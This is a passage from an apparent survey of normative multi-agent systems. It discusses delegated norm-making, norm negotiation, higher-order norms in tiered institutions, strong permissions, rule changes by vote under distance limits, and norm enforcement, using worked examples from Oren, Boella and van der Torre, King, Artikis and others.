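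Marino and colleagues' model provides a different solution. They distinguish standing powers from one-off powers, which disappear when their holder uses them, and they use a separate rule to retire a power. For the broker whose power to sell outlives the sale, they add a rule that selling deactivates the power. A similar rule could retire *G* as soon as Alice uses it, so *G* would not have to mention itself.

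### Simultaneous changes and conflicting norms

Oren, Luck and Miles leave open what happens when several agents change the norms at the same moment. A system must settle this once two people hold the same power. Suppose Alice deletes the students' duty to submit a paper by 1 June while Bob replaces it with a duty to submit by 8 June. If Bob's change comes first, the duty Alice meant to delete is already gone, and the students must submit by 8 June. If Alice's comes first, Bob has nothing to replace, and the system must either reject his change, which leaves the students with no duty to submit, or add the new duty anyway.

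In Marino and colleagues' model, actions happen one at a time, and a designer can trace every order in which they might occur. Each action first removes the powers and duties it deactivates and then adds those it activates, so any power or duty that the same action both removes and adds ends up in force. This rule covers only the effects of a single action. If two agents' actions give different results in different orders, the designer still has to decide which result is right or require the agents to take turns.

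Oren, Luck and Miles also do not guarantee that delegates' norms will be compatible. Alice can require students to attend a seminar on Friday morning while Bob requires them to attend a laboratory at the same time. Each norm matches its template and neither professor has exceeded their powers, but no student can obey both norms. Template matching cannot detect this kind of conflict because it does not compare a norm with the others in force.

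Later logics make such consequences easier to work out in advance. In *Dynamic Logic of Legal Competences*, Dong and Roy (2021) describe how legal acts change what people must and may do, using a formalism originally developed to describe how new information changes what people know. Their logic has a complete set of axioms and reduces statements about norm-changing powers to statements about static positions. They apply it to a case in German contract law to separate what someone is legally able to do from what the law permits. Such a logic can help a designer derive what would follow if Bob used his power, but it doesn't stop him from using that power badly.

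A designer could instead have software generate norms that fit together from the start. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) surveys this work on norm synthesis. One system, IRON, produces norms while the agents are running and aims to avoid both conflicts and over-regulation. Another synthesises norms when the agents request them. But the survey reports that finding even one conditional norm with a deadline that correctly sorts examples of good and bad behaviour is NP-complete, meaning no known method is fast in every case. Finding a set of such norms, or the smallest adequate revision to an existing one, is also NP-complete. A delegate with full authority to amend the rules may therefore have no practical way to find the best amendment.

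### Which norms a power-holder would choose

A template limits the norms a delegate can make, and the delegate's goals influence which of these it makes. Oren and colleagues work out what obligations an agent with normative power should introduce to serve its own goals. They represent all possible courses of events as a branching tree and describe each agent by its preferences among the tree's paths. They then look for Nash equilibria, combinations of strategies in which no agent would do better by changing only its own strategy.

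In their example, a student borrows a library book and wants to keep it until week 3, but the library requires its return by week 2. The library cannot fine anyone itself. It considers introducing an obligation under which a student who still has the book in week 2 owes a fine to a separate finance agent. Without the obligation, the system has two equilibria, one in which the student returns the book on time and one in which the student keeps it. With it, only the first remains, because the student returns the book to avoid the fine and so never has to pay it.

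This result assumes that avoiding a fine matters more to the student than any other goal. If finishing the project mattered more, the student might keep the book and pay. The library also relies on the finance agent to impose the fine if the book is late, which the agent would do in the equilibrium that Oren and colleagues describe.

They generalise the example into a rule for agents deciding whether to add obligations. Every equilibrium of the new system should be at least as good for those agents as every equilibrium of the old one. Where they are indifferent between the outcomes, the new system should have fewer equilibria, but at least one, so that the agents can coordinate more easily. The rule uses other agents' preferences only to predict their responses. It would recommend a norm that slightly benefits the library and ruins the student's project, so long as the student obeyed. A centre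 that delegates norm-making to a self-interested agent should expect norms of this kind wherever the templates allow them.

### Making norms together

An alternative is to require the agents who will live under a norm to agree on it. Boella and van der Torre (2004), in *Delta*, call their version the social delegation cycle. The agents' individual desires produce a group goal, the group goal produces a norm that tells each agent what to do, and the agents accept the norm if it fulfils their original desires.

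Boella and van der Torre, in *Norm Negotiation in Multiagent Systems*, turn the cycle into a negotiation and first illustrate it with game theory. A prisoner's dilemma with made-up numbers illustrates their three tests. Two agents each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Without a norm, an agent can guarantee itself only 1, by defecting. The agents set a goal of 3 each, and a norm that both must cooperate meets it. But the norm isn't stable, because an agent who defects while the other obeys gets 5 instead of 3. With a fine of 3, that agent would get only 2, so both do better by complying. A norm to drive on the right needs no fine, since nobody gains by driving on the left when everyone else is on the right.

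Game theory doesn't explain how the agents arrive at the goal of 3, so Boella and van der Torre replace the numbers with rules that represent desires. The negotiators can propose a group goal only if it results from a proper merger of those desires. The merged goal must be consistent whenever the background constraints are. If all the desires are compatible, the merger must keep them all. Rewording a desire without changing its meaning must not change the result, and a merger between two agents can't completely favor one of them.

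One of their examples, restated here with everyday desires, has four agents. The first wants a street market on Saturday, and the second wants a bus service. The third wants the road closed if there is a market, and the fourth wants it open if there are buses. The group can't adopt all four desires, because the road would have to be both open and closed. It could drop the fourth desire and have a market and buses with the road closed, or drop the first and keep the buses and both conditional desires about the road. The postulates allow either, so the outcome depends on which proposal the negotiators make and accept.

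Turning the goal into a norm is a planning problem. A proposal consists of a set of obligations and a set of sanctions or rewards. It must be possible for everyone to fulfil these obligations and all existing ones without violating anything, and the group must reach its goal if they do. The agents must also dislike the sanctions and want the rewards. The first condition rules out conflicts, such as two duties to be in different rooms on Friday morning, which Oren, Luck and Miles do not check for.

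In Boella and van der Torre's main example, agents need to complete five tasks to reach the best result. One kind of agent can do tasks 1 to 3, another can do 2 to 4, and a third can do 3 to 5. All of them want the tasks done but would rather not do the work. Each task needs most, but not all, of the agents who share it, so each agent is tempted to leave it to the others. The proposals therefore include sanctions. In a negotiation among three representatives, the first proposes to do task 1, leaving task 2 to the second and tasks 3 to 5 to the third. The third refuses. The second then offers to take task 3 as well, and everyone agrees.

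Representatives can negotiate for larger groups, but each agent still has to accept the norm. An agent accepts a norm if it fulfils some desire of the agent's that would otherwise go unfulfilled, and if every other agent finds it best to comply when everyone else complies. Boella and van der Torre describe acceptance as a judgement that the advantages outweigh the disadvantages, but their formal conditions are weaker because neither compares the two. An agent could therefore accept a norm that fulfilled a minor desire and frustrated a major one. It can weigh the disadvantages earlier, during negotiation, by comparing a proposal with what would probably follow if it refused. But the method for this comparison, reasoning backwards from the end of the negotiation, requires a limit on the number of rounds and becomes unwieldy unless all the agents know one another's desires.

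Boella, Caire and van der Torre (2008), in *Norm negotiation in online multi-player games*, build the cycle into a communication protocol. Players first tell one another their goals and powers, then propose group goals, and then propose obligations and sanctions to achieve those goals. However, an agent may misstate its goals if it expects to gain by it, so the fairness of the merger depends on agents reporting their desires accurately.

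### One legislator or many negotiators

A normative power and the social delegation cycle differ mainly in whose agreement a new norm needs. A professor with the right power binds students whether or not they agree. In the cycle, every negotiator must accept a proposal, and any negotiator can end the negotiation when it is its turn to propose. Boella and van der Torre warn that a single agent acting as legislator is vulnerable to attack and fraud. Negotiation avoids that weakness, but someone must design a fair and efficient protocol for it.

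Boella and van der Torre also draw on earlier work by Conte and colleagues about when an autonomous agent will recognise a norm. In that work, an authority is entitled to issue only prescriptions that aim at the general interest, and an agent will not take a prescription as a norm if it believes the prescription serves only the issuer's private desires. This is a higher standard than the library's, which was only that the student should return the book. Boella and van der Torre concede that agents may obey a norm they do not accept in order to avoid sanctions, but argue that a really effective norm needs acceptance as well as fear of sanctions.

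Goal-setting treats negotiating agents symmetrically, but when they divide up the work, an agent's abilities may give it a strategic advantage or disadvantage. The only agent able to do task 5 can demand a lighter share of the other tasks, or can end up with task 5 every time. Requiring unanimity also protects the status quo. If a marketplace needs everyone's consent to set a shipping deadline, one seller who profits from late shipping can block every proposal.

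Boella and van der Torre's cycle also leaves out the negotiation of permissions and constitutive norms, both of which a legislator can create. Their agents could therefore agree that sellers must ship within three days but not on what counts as shipping. The model also treats violations and sanctions as automatic, so it has no officials who might fail to act.

Joint norm-making also requires a prior grant of authority. The agents' agreement changes the normative system only because some rule gives it that effect, and somebody chose that rule. A centre can therefore combine joint norm-making with delegation to a single agent. In Oren, Luck and Miles's terms, it could give one agent the power to insert norms about shipping, and make the consent of two-thirds of the sellers part of the context in which that power works. The delegate could then propose a deadline to the sellers, and one seller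 who profits from lateness could no longer block it.

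## Limiting what delegated rule-makers may do

A norm template limits which norms a delegate can create. If a professor's template does not cover washing cars, ordering a student to wash one creates no duty. Templates work when the centre can say in advance which kinds of norm are acceptable. Often it knows only that some norms would do harm in certain circumstances, or that an abrupt change would be disruptive whatever its content. Researchers have therefore proposed other limits. A centre can issue norms about which norms the delegate imposes, grant agents permissions that the delegate cannot override, or let agents vote on new rules but restrict how much a single proposal may change. A norm that breaks one of these limits may never come into force, may exist without effect, or may bind everyone until somebody repeals it.

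### Institutions that govern institutions

The designers of an institution are autonomous too, and may write norms that infringe agents' rights or clash with other institutions. To address this, King, Li and colleagues (2015), in *A Framework for Institutions Governing Institutions*, place the institution under another one, much as European Union directives govern the legislation of member states. The institutions form tiers above the multi-agent system, which is tier 0. Tier 1 imposes norms on the agents, tier 2 imposes norms about tier 1's norms, and each further tier governs only the one directly below it.

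In their example, a requestor wants people to photograph storm damage with their phones and offers each provider a contract. The contract is tier 1, because it would bind the provider. The provider's service policy, which determines which contracts are acceptable, is tier 2. A provider's employer could add a third tier with norms about the policy, for instance that it should demand payment. The same structure fits delegation, with the centre writing tier 2 and the delegate writing tier 1.

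A *fluent* is a fact that can start and stop being true, such as a provider's being in a certain street. King and colleagues treat norms as fluents too, since norms come into force and lapse. Their normative fluents take two forms:

- *obl(a, d)* is an obligation that the aim *a* come about before the deadline *d*. It is discharged if *a* comes strictly before *d*, and violated if *d* comes first.
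- *pro(a, d)* is a prohibition on *a* until *d*. It is violated if *a* comes before *d* or at the same moment, and discharged if *d* comes first.

Anything that no norm prohibits is permitted. The aim and the deadline can each be an event or a fluent, and because norms are fluents, either can be another norm. A norm that contains another norm in this way is a higher-order norm. The contract obliges the provider to send a photo before leaving the street, which is the ordinary norm *obl(photo, leave)*. The service policy contains two higher-order norms:

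- *obl(accept, obl(photo, leave))* requires the provider's acceptance of a request to come before the contract imposes the duty to send a photo.
- *pro(obl(location, leave), leave)*, which starts when the provider enters a sensitive street, prohibits the contract from imposing a duty to reveal the provider's location until the provider has left.

To check whether a contract complies, a program works through a *trace*, a sequence of events in the outside world. At each step it applies tier 1's constitutive rules, for example that entering street B while in street A counts as leaving street A. It then works out which norms start, end or are violated. It passes the resulting norms and violations to tier 2, which treats them as facts to be judged like any others. Tier 2 can refer to tier 1's norms but can start and end only its own, so it cannot repeal a bad clause in the contract.

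Violations travel upwards as well, so the program must separate the delegate's violations from those of the agents below. For each tier *i*, King and colleagues define a set *Vᵢ*, which contains the violations recorded at tier *i* + 1 that no tier from 1 to *i* has already recorded. Tier *i* is non-compliant for a trace if *Vᵢ* contains anything. (Their printed condition has *Vᵢ₊₁* at this point, which looks like a slip, because it would leave the top pair of tiers without a test.)

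### A trace with three events

King and colleagues run the contract and the policy on a trace in which the requestor asks for a photo of street A, the provider moves to street B, which is sensitive, and the requestor asks where the provider is. The program evaluates the contract's norms one step after they take effect, so each breach of the policy appears one row below the contract norm that caused it.

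| Event | Norms that start | Violations recorded |
|---|---|---|
| The requestor asks for a photo of street A | Contract: send the photo before leaving street A. Policy: acceptance must come before that duty | None |
| The provider enters street B, which counts as leaving street A | Policy: no duty to reveal the location until the provider leaves street B | The provider left without sending the photo. The contract imposed the photo duty before the provider had accepted |
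| The requestor asks for the provider's location | Contract: reveal the location before leaving street B | None |
| None | None | The contract imposed a location duty in a sensitive street |

The provider's failure to send the photo is an ordinary violation of the contract. The other two are second-order violations, which make the contract non-compliant with the policy.

The photo clause breaks the policy every time somebody asks for a photo. The request triggers both the duty and the policy's requirement of prior acceptance, so acceptance can never come first. The location clause breaks the policy only if the requestor asks while the provider is in a sensitive street. A trace in which the provider stays in ordinary streets would not reveal this problem, which is a reason to test more than one trace. King and colleagues' program can check a single trace of interest or every possible trace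 up to a chosen length.

Detecting the bad clause does not cancel it. The program removes a norm once it is violated, so by the end of the trace the policy's prohibition is gone but the duty to reveal the location remains. A provider who signed this contract and did not reveal being in street B would be breaking it. The check helps because the provider can run it before signing and reject the contract.

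It also depends on someone supplying accurate information. In the example, King and colleagues assume that a trusted third party can verify that the provider is in a sensitive street without revealing which one. If the third party gets this wrong, the policy prohibits harmless clauses or allows harmful ones.

### Finding the smallest repair

The delegate cannot tell from a list of violations how to fix them. King and colleagues pass the list to *inductive logic programming*, a technique that searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. Here the violations are examples of what must not happen. The search looks for changes to the contract that remove them while minimising a measure such as the number of conditions added to or deleted from the rules.

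King and colleagues present two of the suggestions it produces. One starts the photo duty when the provider accepts the request instead of when the requestor makes it. The other starts the location duty only if the provider's location is not sensitive. Both leave the rest of the contract unchanged.

However, counting changes is a crude way to choose between repairs. Moving the start of the photo duty from request to acceptance takes two changes, deleting the request condition and adding an acceptance condition. Adding the acceptance condition while keeping the request condition would take only one. But the model allows only one outside event at a time, so a duty that required both at the same moment would never start, and the requestor would never get a photo even though the contract complied.

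*Governing Governance* (King, 2016), a doctoral thesis that develops the framework further, aims for repairs that stay as close as possible to the designers' original intentions. The violations don't show what those intentions were, so someone who knows the contract's purpose still has to choose among the suggested repairs.

### Why let the delegate break a higher-order norm?

King and colleagues prefer a norm that the lower authority can break to a hard block on the location clause, although a hard block would have made checking unnecessary. A breakable norm leaves the requestor three choices. It can delete the clause. It can replace it with an acceptable clause that serves the same purpose, for example by asking for the location once the provider has left the sensitive street. Or it can keep the clause and accept the consequence, which here is that the provider rejects the contract. If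 few providers ever visit sensitive streets, the requestor may lose less by keeping the clause than by rewriting its contract.

This follows the principle of subsidiarity, under which a higher level of government leaves the local level to do whatever it can do for itself. The local authority often knows things that the centre does not, including how much a particular norm is worth. But the arrangement works only if non-compliance has consequences for the delegate. A provider can refuse to sign, but a centre that has already handed over authority needs another sanction. King and colleagues leave punishment for non-compliance after a deadline to future work.

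A delegate that weighs the penalty for non-compliance against its own gain may ignore the harm to others. Suppose it pays a fine of 100 for each forbidden norm it keeps and gains 150 from each. It will keep such a norm even if the agents under it lose 1,000. The fine has to reflect those agents' losses, or the delegate will be able to gain by harming them.

Another limitation of King and colleagues' model is that a clause violates the policy only when an event triggers it and it imposes a forbidden norm, so a clause that has not yet been triggered does not count. King and colleagues acknowledge that real instruments such as EU directives work differently, since a member state can breach a directive just by having the wrong legislation. Checking every trace in advance partly addresses this limitation by finding clauses that could cause a violation later.

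King's thesis combines this looser control with a stricter kind. Designers are "loosely tied" in what they may design, because they can breach a human-rights charter and face the consequences. They are "strongly tied" in how they enact changes, because the procedural rules are constitutive norms, which determine what counts as enacting a change. For example, a parliamentary vote counts as enacting a law, but a minister's announcement does not. An attempt that ignores these rules has no effect, so it needs no punishment. Working out which changes are lawful can be hard, though, because each change can alter the circumstances that determine whether the next one is valid.

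### Permissions that a lower authority cannot override

Constitutive norms can also limit the content of the norms a delegate enacts. In a hierarchy of authorities, a permission from a higher authority can make a lower authority's prohibition ineffective. Permissions therefore matter more here than they seem to in everyday life, where "permitted" often means only that nobody has forbidden something. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright called that weak permission and distinguished it from strong permission, which exists because a norm grants it.

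Strong permissions, which an authority grants explicitly, can seem unnecessary in a system with only one authority. *Multiagent Games with Permissive Norms* (Hansen and van der Torre, 2008) describes a game by the philosopher David Lewis in which a master gives orders to a slave. Whatever the master has not forbidden is permitted, so the master does not need to permit anything explicitly.

In an example from the legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin, a ruler named Rex appoints a Minister who can make laws but cannot alter Rex's commands and permissions. Rex permits hunting on Saturdays, although nobody has forbidden it. When the Minister then prohibits hunting all week, the prohibition holds only from Sunday to Friday. Rex's permission changed nothing when he issued it, but it limited what the Minister could later prohibit.

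Boella and van der Torre built a formal model of such hierarchies, which Hansen and van der Torre summarise. It extends the input/output logic in which Boella and van der Torre also defined delegation of power. The two norms are:

- the Minister's prohibition, *(⊤, ¬hunt)*, which outputs "no hunting" in all circumstances
- Rex's permission, *(saturday, hunt)*, which outputs "hunting" on Saturdays.

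The model determines what the subjects must do by first identifying the largest sets of norms that contain no contradiction. It then selects the set whose norms come from the higher authority. On Saturday the prohibition and the permission contradict each other, so they fall into separate sets. The model selects the set that contains only the permission, because it comes from Rex, the higher authority. That set contains no obligations, so hunting is not forbidden on Saturday. On Sunday the permission does not apply, so the two norms are consistent and the prohibition applies.

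The test for contradiction adds permissions one at a time, because testing them together can make harmless permissions look contradictory. For example, a hunter may be permitted to hunt in the north wood at noon and also permitted to hunt in the south wood at noon, but cannot do both. Earlier definitions in the same logic left permissions out of the test altogether, so a general prohibition on killing still applied to killing in self-defence, even if the code explicitly permitted it.

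Boella and van der Torre also explain how Rex's permission was useful before the Minister acted. A norm is *weakly redundant* if removing it would not change what the present norms require, and *strongly redundant* if removing it would make no difference however the authorities later extended the system. Rex's permission was weakly redundant on the first day but never strongly redundant. A centre that deleted every rule without a present effect would therefore lose some of its protection against its delegates.

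It also matters which norm prevails when two conflict. Lawyers use the principles that higher norms defeat lower ones and that later norms defeat earlier ones. Here the principles conflict, because the Minister's prohibition is lower but later than Rex's permission. If recency took priority over rank, the Minister could undo anything Rex permitted by prohibiting it a day later.

### What a permission from above can and cannot protect

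The model also gives each authority an area of *competence*, the set of contents it may permit or forbid. A Minister for hunting, for example, has no competence over fishing. Competence resembles a norm template but is coarser, because it covers only what a norm requires and not the conditions under which the norm applies. A Minister competent to forbid hunting can therefore forbid it on any day. To protect Saturdays, Rex must either write the day into the content or rely on the permission.

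The Minister could still get around this protection by requiring everyone who hunts on Saturday to buy an expensive licence first. Because a person can both buy a licence and hunt, this norm does not contradict the permission and takes full effect. If the licence costs more than most people earn, hardly anyone will hunt. To prevent this, Rex would have to permit hunting *without a licence* and anticipate any other obstacles the Minister might create.

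Nobody has to repeal a prohibition that has no effect, but whoever enforces the rules has to know that it has none. A gamekeeper who has read only the Minister's decree will arrest people on Saturday. In a system of software agents, whoever applies the norms must therefore consult the whole hierarchy. Hansen and van der Torre noted that nobody had yet studied the proof theory of this new kind of permission. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) later showed how to compute permissions that act as exceptions to opposite obligations, using a logic in which some rules can defeat others.

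King and colleagues compare their approach with Boella and van der Torre's and describe their own higher-order norms as "violatable, rather than derogative". In the hunting case, Rex could issue a norm on Saturday morning that prohibits the Minister from prohibiting hunting before Sunday, written *pro(pro(hunt, sunday), sunday)* in King and colleagues' notation. If the Minister prohibits hunting anyway, the prohibition violates Rex's norm but still stands. Someone who hunts on Saturday therefore violates the Minister's norm, whereas under Bulygin's rules the hunter has done nothing wrong.

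Making the prohibition ineffective therefore protects the hunter better, provided the gamekeepers know the rules. A higher-order norm works better when something unforeseen happens. If rabies breaks out on a Friday night, a Minister under a higher-order norm can close the woods and explain later, whereas under Bulygin's rules hunting continues until Rex withdraws his permission. A centre might reasonably make prohibitions ineffective when they infringe agents' basic rights, and use higher-order norms for matters on which the delegate is likely to know more.

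### Global policies about local policies

A higher authority's permission can remove the effect of a norm that a lower authority made, but it cannot supply a norm that the lower authority failed to make. This matters in communities whose members keep control of their own resources. Suppose several laboratories pool their computers and agree that each should let the others use a tenth of its storage. The community cannot grant access to a member's disk, so it has to issue a global policy about what its members' local policies should be. Boella and van der Torre (2004), in *Local vs Global Policies and Centralized vs Decentralized Control in Virtual Communities*, connect this relation between global and local policies with how centralised a community's control is.

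Von Wright's theory of norms provides terms for describing these limits. An authority that issues a norm is a *sub-authority* if a higher norm governs that act, and *sovereign* if none does. Von Wright was particularly interested in higher-order permissions, which allow an authority to issue norms with a certain content. Such a permission determines which norms the sub-authority may issue but doesn't require it to issue any. In *delegation of will*, an idea that goes back to von Wright, the higher authority wants the subjects to be under a certain norm and gets the sub-authority to issue it. The laboratories need delegation of will, because permission to share storage would not oblige anyone to share it.

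If a laboratory ignores the global policy and writes no local policy, the others have nothing to use. The community can detect the omission and punish it, for example by suspending the laboratory's access to shared storage. It could also reserve the power to write the missing policy itself, but that would give the centre some of the control that the members had kept.

King and colleagues' notation can express a duty to impose a duty by putting one obligation inside another. It has no explicit permissions, so a duty to *permit* something must be written as a prohibition on prohibiting it. The laboratories might write *pro(pro(use_storage, month_end), month_end)*. A laboratory could comply with this and still share nothing. If its software refused every outside connection by default, the other members would be permitted to use the disk but unable to do so. To prevent this, the global policy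 would have to require action, such as opening an account for each member.

### Letting agents change the rules by vote

The limits described so far assume a separate authority above the rule-maker. *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (Artikis, 2010) instead lets the agents governed by the rules change them while the system runs. A designer might want this in case many sensors in a network fail at once, voters learn to manipulate a voting procedure, or an organisation proves inefficient.

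Artikis's example is a protocol for sharing one resource, such as a processor. Agents called subjects ask for access, a chair decides who gets it, and a server operates the resource for whoever holds it. Most of the rules are fixed. Three features can change:

- how the chair picks the next user, which has four options, such as first come, first served or a random draw
- how many times in a row one subject may get access, which can be 3, 6 or 9
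- whether the user may run anything, or only the kind of job named in the request.

Together these give 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible versions of the protocol, which Artikis calls specification points.

A subject who wants a different version of the rules proposes it. If a second subject supports the proposal and nobody objects, the change takes effect without a vote. If somebody objects, the agents argue about the proposal and then vote in a *meta-protocol*, a procedure for changing the rules of another procedure. The agents can vote to change the meta-protocol's own rules, such as the majority it requires, in a second meta-protocol above it. Artikis's example stops at this second level, whose rules nobody can change.

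One of the two limits on proposals restricts the power to propose. A subject has no power to propose a version that gives priority to certain jobs but lets the user run anything, because anyone could jump the queue by naming a favoured job and running another. This excludes 3 of the 24 versions. A subject can still send such a proposal, but the others ignore it and it never reaches a vote. The designer can check all 24 versions before launch with a program called the Causal Calculator, so the agents don't have to do a slow calculation while the system is running.

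The other limit restricts permission. A subject may propose a new version only if that version is close enough to the current one and its expected benefit to the system either reaches a set threshold or exceeds that of the current version. The second alternative lets a system in serious trouble improve step by step, even if no single step reaches the threshold. When the current version falls below the threshold, a further rule can oblige subjects to propose any permitted version that is better.

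### How a distance limit works

The designer measures the distance between two versions by giving each option a whole number and applying a formula to the differences. Artikis's experiments use a weighted Manhattan metric, which multiplies each difference by a weight and adds the results.

Some invented numbers illustrate the method. Let the four ways of picking a user be 0 for first come, first served, 1 for a random draw, 2 for priority to subjects without sanctions, and 3 for priority to certain jobs. Let the limits of 3, 6 and 9 turns be 0, 1 and 2, and let the rule about jobs be 0 for "anything" and 1 for "only the job named". Suppose the way of picking a user has a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 1. Moving from first come, first served with 3 turns and any job to priority for certain jobs with 9 turns and only the job named has a distance of

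(2 × 3) + (1 × 2) + (1 × 1) = 9.

If the limit is 3, no subject may propose this change in one go. But the agents can get there in three permitted steps of exactly 3, provided that each step also passes the test of expected benefit:

| Step | Way of picking a user | Turns in a row | Jobs allowed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | First come, first served | 3 | Any | – |
| 1 | Random draw | 3 | Only the job named | 3 |
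| 2 | Priority to subjects without sanctions | 6 | Only the job named | 3 |
| 3 | Priority to certain jobs | 9 | Only the job named | 3 |

The limit therefore makes change gradual, as Artikis intends, without restricting where the rules end up. Each step lets the agents see how the new version works before going further. To limit the total change, a centre could measure distance from the original version, but the agents would then have less room to adapt. Artikis also mentions limits on how often the rules may change and on how many changes one agent may propose, which would give a centre more time to react.

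Which rule changes the limit allows depends on how the designer numbered the options. With different numbering, a random draw might have been too far from first come, first served for the first step to be allowed. The permitted distance can also change while the system runs. Designated agents could raise it when conditions change sharply, or the members could alter it by a procedure like the one for altering the rules. Either arrangement lets those who can raise the limit avoid being bound by it.

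### A change that broke the limit and took effect

A proposal that exceeds the permitted distance or fails the test of expected benefit is forbidden but not void. Artikis shows the consequences through an example with a chair and six subjects. At the start, the chair serves subjects in the order they ask, and any change to the rules needs a 75 per cent majority. Subjects 1, 2, 3 and 5 have asked for access, in that order. Subjects 3 and 5 would like a random draw, which might get them access sooner.

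Subject 3 first proposes changing the voting rule so that a simple majority is enough to change how the resource is shared. The proposal is permitted and passes by five votes to one, which meets the 75 per cent required at the upper level of voting. Subject 5 then proposes the random draw. This proposal is forbidden because its expected benefit is below both the threshold and the current version's expected benefit. Subject 5 still has the power to make it, so the vote goes ahead. As a sanction, subject 5 loses the right to take part.

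The proposal passes by three votes to two, and the chair later gives access to subject 3. It would have failed under the original rule, which required 75 per cent, because it received only 60. The sanction did not affect the outcome, since subject 5's vote would have made the count four to two, or 67 per cent, which would not have changed the result under either rule. The sanction also did not apply to subject 3, who had seconded the forbidden proposal and benefited from it. Artikis points out that a designer could restrict seconding in a similar way, and could oblige subjects to object to forbidden proposals.

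The weak point was the voting rule, which the agents legitimately changed before they needed the new version. Each proposal was tested separately, and no test checked what the first would make possible. A designer could require a larger majority to change the voting rule than to change the rules it protects, but five of the six subjects were in favour, so the required majority would have had to be above 83 per cent to stop them.

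Officials in the meta-protocol can also fail. A change takes effect only when the chair declares that the motion has passed. Artikis and Pitt describe a similar voting procedure in *Engineering Norm-Governed Systems*, where the chair always has the power to close the ballot but has permission to do so only after a certain time. A chair could therefore close it as soon as the side it prefers is ahead. The chair may be sanctioned for closing early, but is penalised only if somebody objects. In their example run, a motion wins by two votes to one, but the chair declares that it was not carried, despite having a duty to declare that it was. In Artikis's resource-sharing system, such a chair could keep the old rules in force against the majority's wishes.

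### One bad rule under different limits

Applying each limit to the same rule shows the practical differences most clearly. Suppose a marketplace gives sellers five days to ship and lets a delegate change the deadline. The operator wants sellers to always have at least two days. The delegate announces a one-day deadline, and a seller ships on the second day.

| Limit | Has the seller violated a valid norm? | Who has to act? |
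|---|---|---|
| A norm template that excludes deadlines under two days | No | Whoever applies the norms must ignore the announcement |
| A permission from the operator to ship on the second day | No | Whoever applies the norms must know that the permission ranks higher |
| A higher-order norm against deadlines under two days | Yes | Someone must detect the breach, and the delegate or another authority must repeal the deadline |
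| A rule forbidding proposals to change the deadline by more than two days at once | Yes, if the proposal passes | Someone must object or vote against it, or propose changing it back |

Making the new deadline ineffective can leave sellers with no deadline at all, so that buyers suffer instead. If the delegate repealed the five-day deadline and then announced a one-day deadline, the repeal may be valid even though the replacement is not. The operator can avoid this by making the repeal take effect only if the replacement is valid.

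The last column also depends on everyone working from the same rules. Artikis describes research by Constantin Serban and Naftaly Minsky on systems in which many separate devices enforce the rules. When the rules change, the devices cannot all update at once, so for a time some apply the old version and others the new. Sellers may keep losing their deposits under a deadline that the operator has already struck down, until every device has updated.

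None of the limits applies to the authority at the top. King and colleagues' highest tier has no monitor, nobody outranks Rex, and the highest vote in Artikis's system follows rules that its designer fixed before launch. Adding another level would leave the new top level without limits, so the centre must decide which level is last. If it gives the delegates control of that level too, they can remove any limit below it, as subjects 3 and 5 did with the 75 per cent majority.

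## Why an agent would enforce a norm, and who checks the enforcer

A limit on a delegate's rules usually achieves little unless some agent notices a breach and acts on it. The same is true of every norm the designer has not regimented. Enforcement takes effort and mostly benefits other agents, so a centre that delegates it has to give the enforcer a reason to do the work and needs a way to find out when the enforcer doesn't.

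### The steps of enforcement

*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) divides enforcement into capabilities that one agent can combine or several can share. A detector identifies an action that a norm regulates. An evaluator decides whether the action complied and which sanction, if any, should follow. It consults a record of past sanctions as well as the norms, so it can treat a repeat offence differently from a first one. An executor applies the sanction. A controller then checks whether the sanction worked, and a legislator revises the norms and sanctions based on the results.

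Infrastructure, meaning software with no goals of its own, can take over some of these steps more easily than others. A marketplace with a three-day shipping limit shows where the difficulties are.

| Step | In the marketplace | Can infrastructure do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notice that a parcel left on the fourth day | Yes, if the system receives the courier's timestamps |
| Evaluate | Decide whether a courier strike excuses the delay | Only if the designer listed the excuses in advance |
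| Choose a sanction | Pick a warning, a fine or a suspension | Yes for a fixed scale, but not if the choice needs judgement |
| Apply the sanction | Withhold the seller's deposit | Yes, if the system holds the deposit |

Hübner, Boissier and colleagues (2010), in *Instrumenting multi-agent organisations with organisational artifacts and agents*, propose infrastructure made of organisational artifacts, shared tools that support agents' activities. An artifact could store the shipping norm and flag the late parcel, and an agent would decide what to do about it. Kitio, Boissier and colleagues wrote about the idea in an earlier paper, *Organisational Artifacts and Agents for Open Multi-Agent Organisations: "Giving the Power Back to ..."*.

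Yan and colleagues put both the norms and the ability to enforce them inside the agents, although a program in each agent still detects violations. They extend a language for programming norms so that each sanction has a rule separate from the norm it supports. In their example, Alice has three seconds to complete a task. If she misses the deadline and there is no record that she is in an emergency, a rule creates a fine of 20. Another norm multiplies the fine by ten and obliges Bob to apply it within two seconds. If Bob fails, a further rule creates a sanction that removes him from the system.

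The program determines only that a sanction is due, and something else has to carry it out. Bob enforces Alice's fine. If he fails to act, the penalty is removal, which Yan and colleagues assume the environment can carry out, so the chain of enforcers ends with that infrastructure. Bob's rule has no exception for emergencies, so he would lose his place even with a good reason for the delay.

Yan and colleagues also apply the language to a model of a yoghurt-bottling plant, where agents that run filling stations judge the agents that control valves. A valve agent with a poor record has to adjust its estimate of the flow rate, and after three violations in a row it has to start a cleaning procedure. If a filling station commits five violations in a row, the agent that manages the plant stops sending it orders. The valve agents carry out the sanctions against themselves. This works because Yan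 and colleagues assume that executors are obedient, which is reasonable when one factory owns every agent. They acknowledge that an executor might decide for itself whether to enforce, which is likely in a marketplace whose enforcers belong to competing firms.

The right size for a sanction depends on its purpose. Derakhshan, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2013), in *Dynamic assignment of roles, rights and responsibilities in normative multi-agent systems*, distinguish sanctions that deter violations from sanctions that compensate for the harm. A library fine can just compensate the library, which may even prefer that a borrower keep an unpopular book too long and pay the fine. A deterrent has to cancel the violator's gain, which it can do only if enforcers normally detect violations and regularly apply the sanction.

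### Predicting the enforcer

Suppose a seller gains 10 by shipping late and loses 50 if sanctioned for it. If the seller thinks the probability of a sanction is 0.1, its expected loss is 5, so it ships late and gains a net 5 on average. At a probability of 0.3, the expected loss is 15, and the seller does better by shipping on time. The two options are equal at 0.2.

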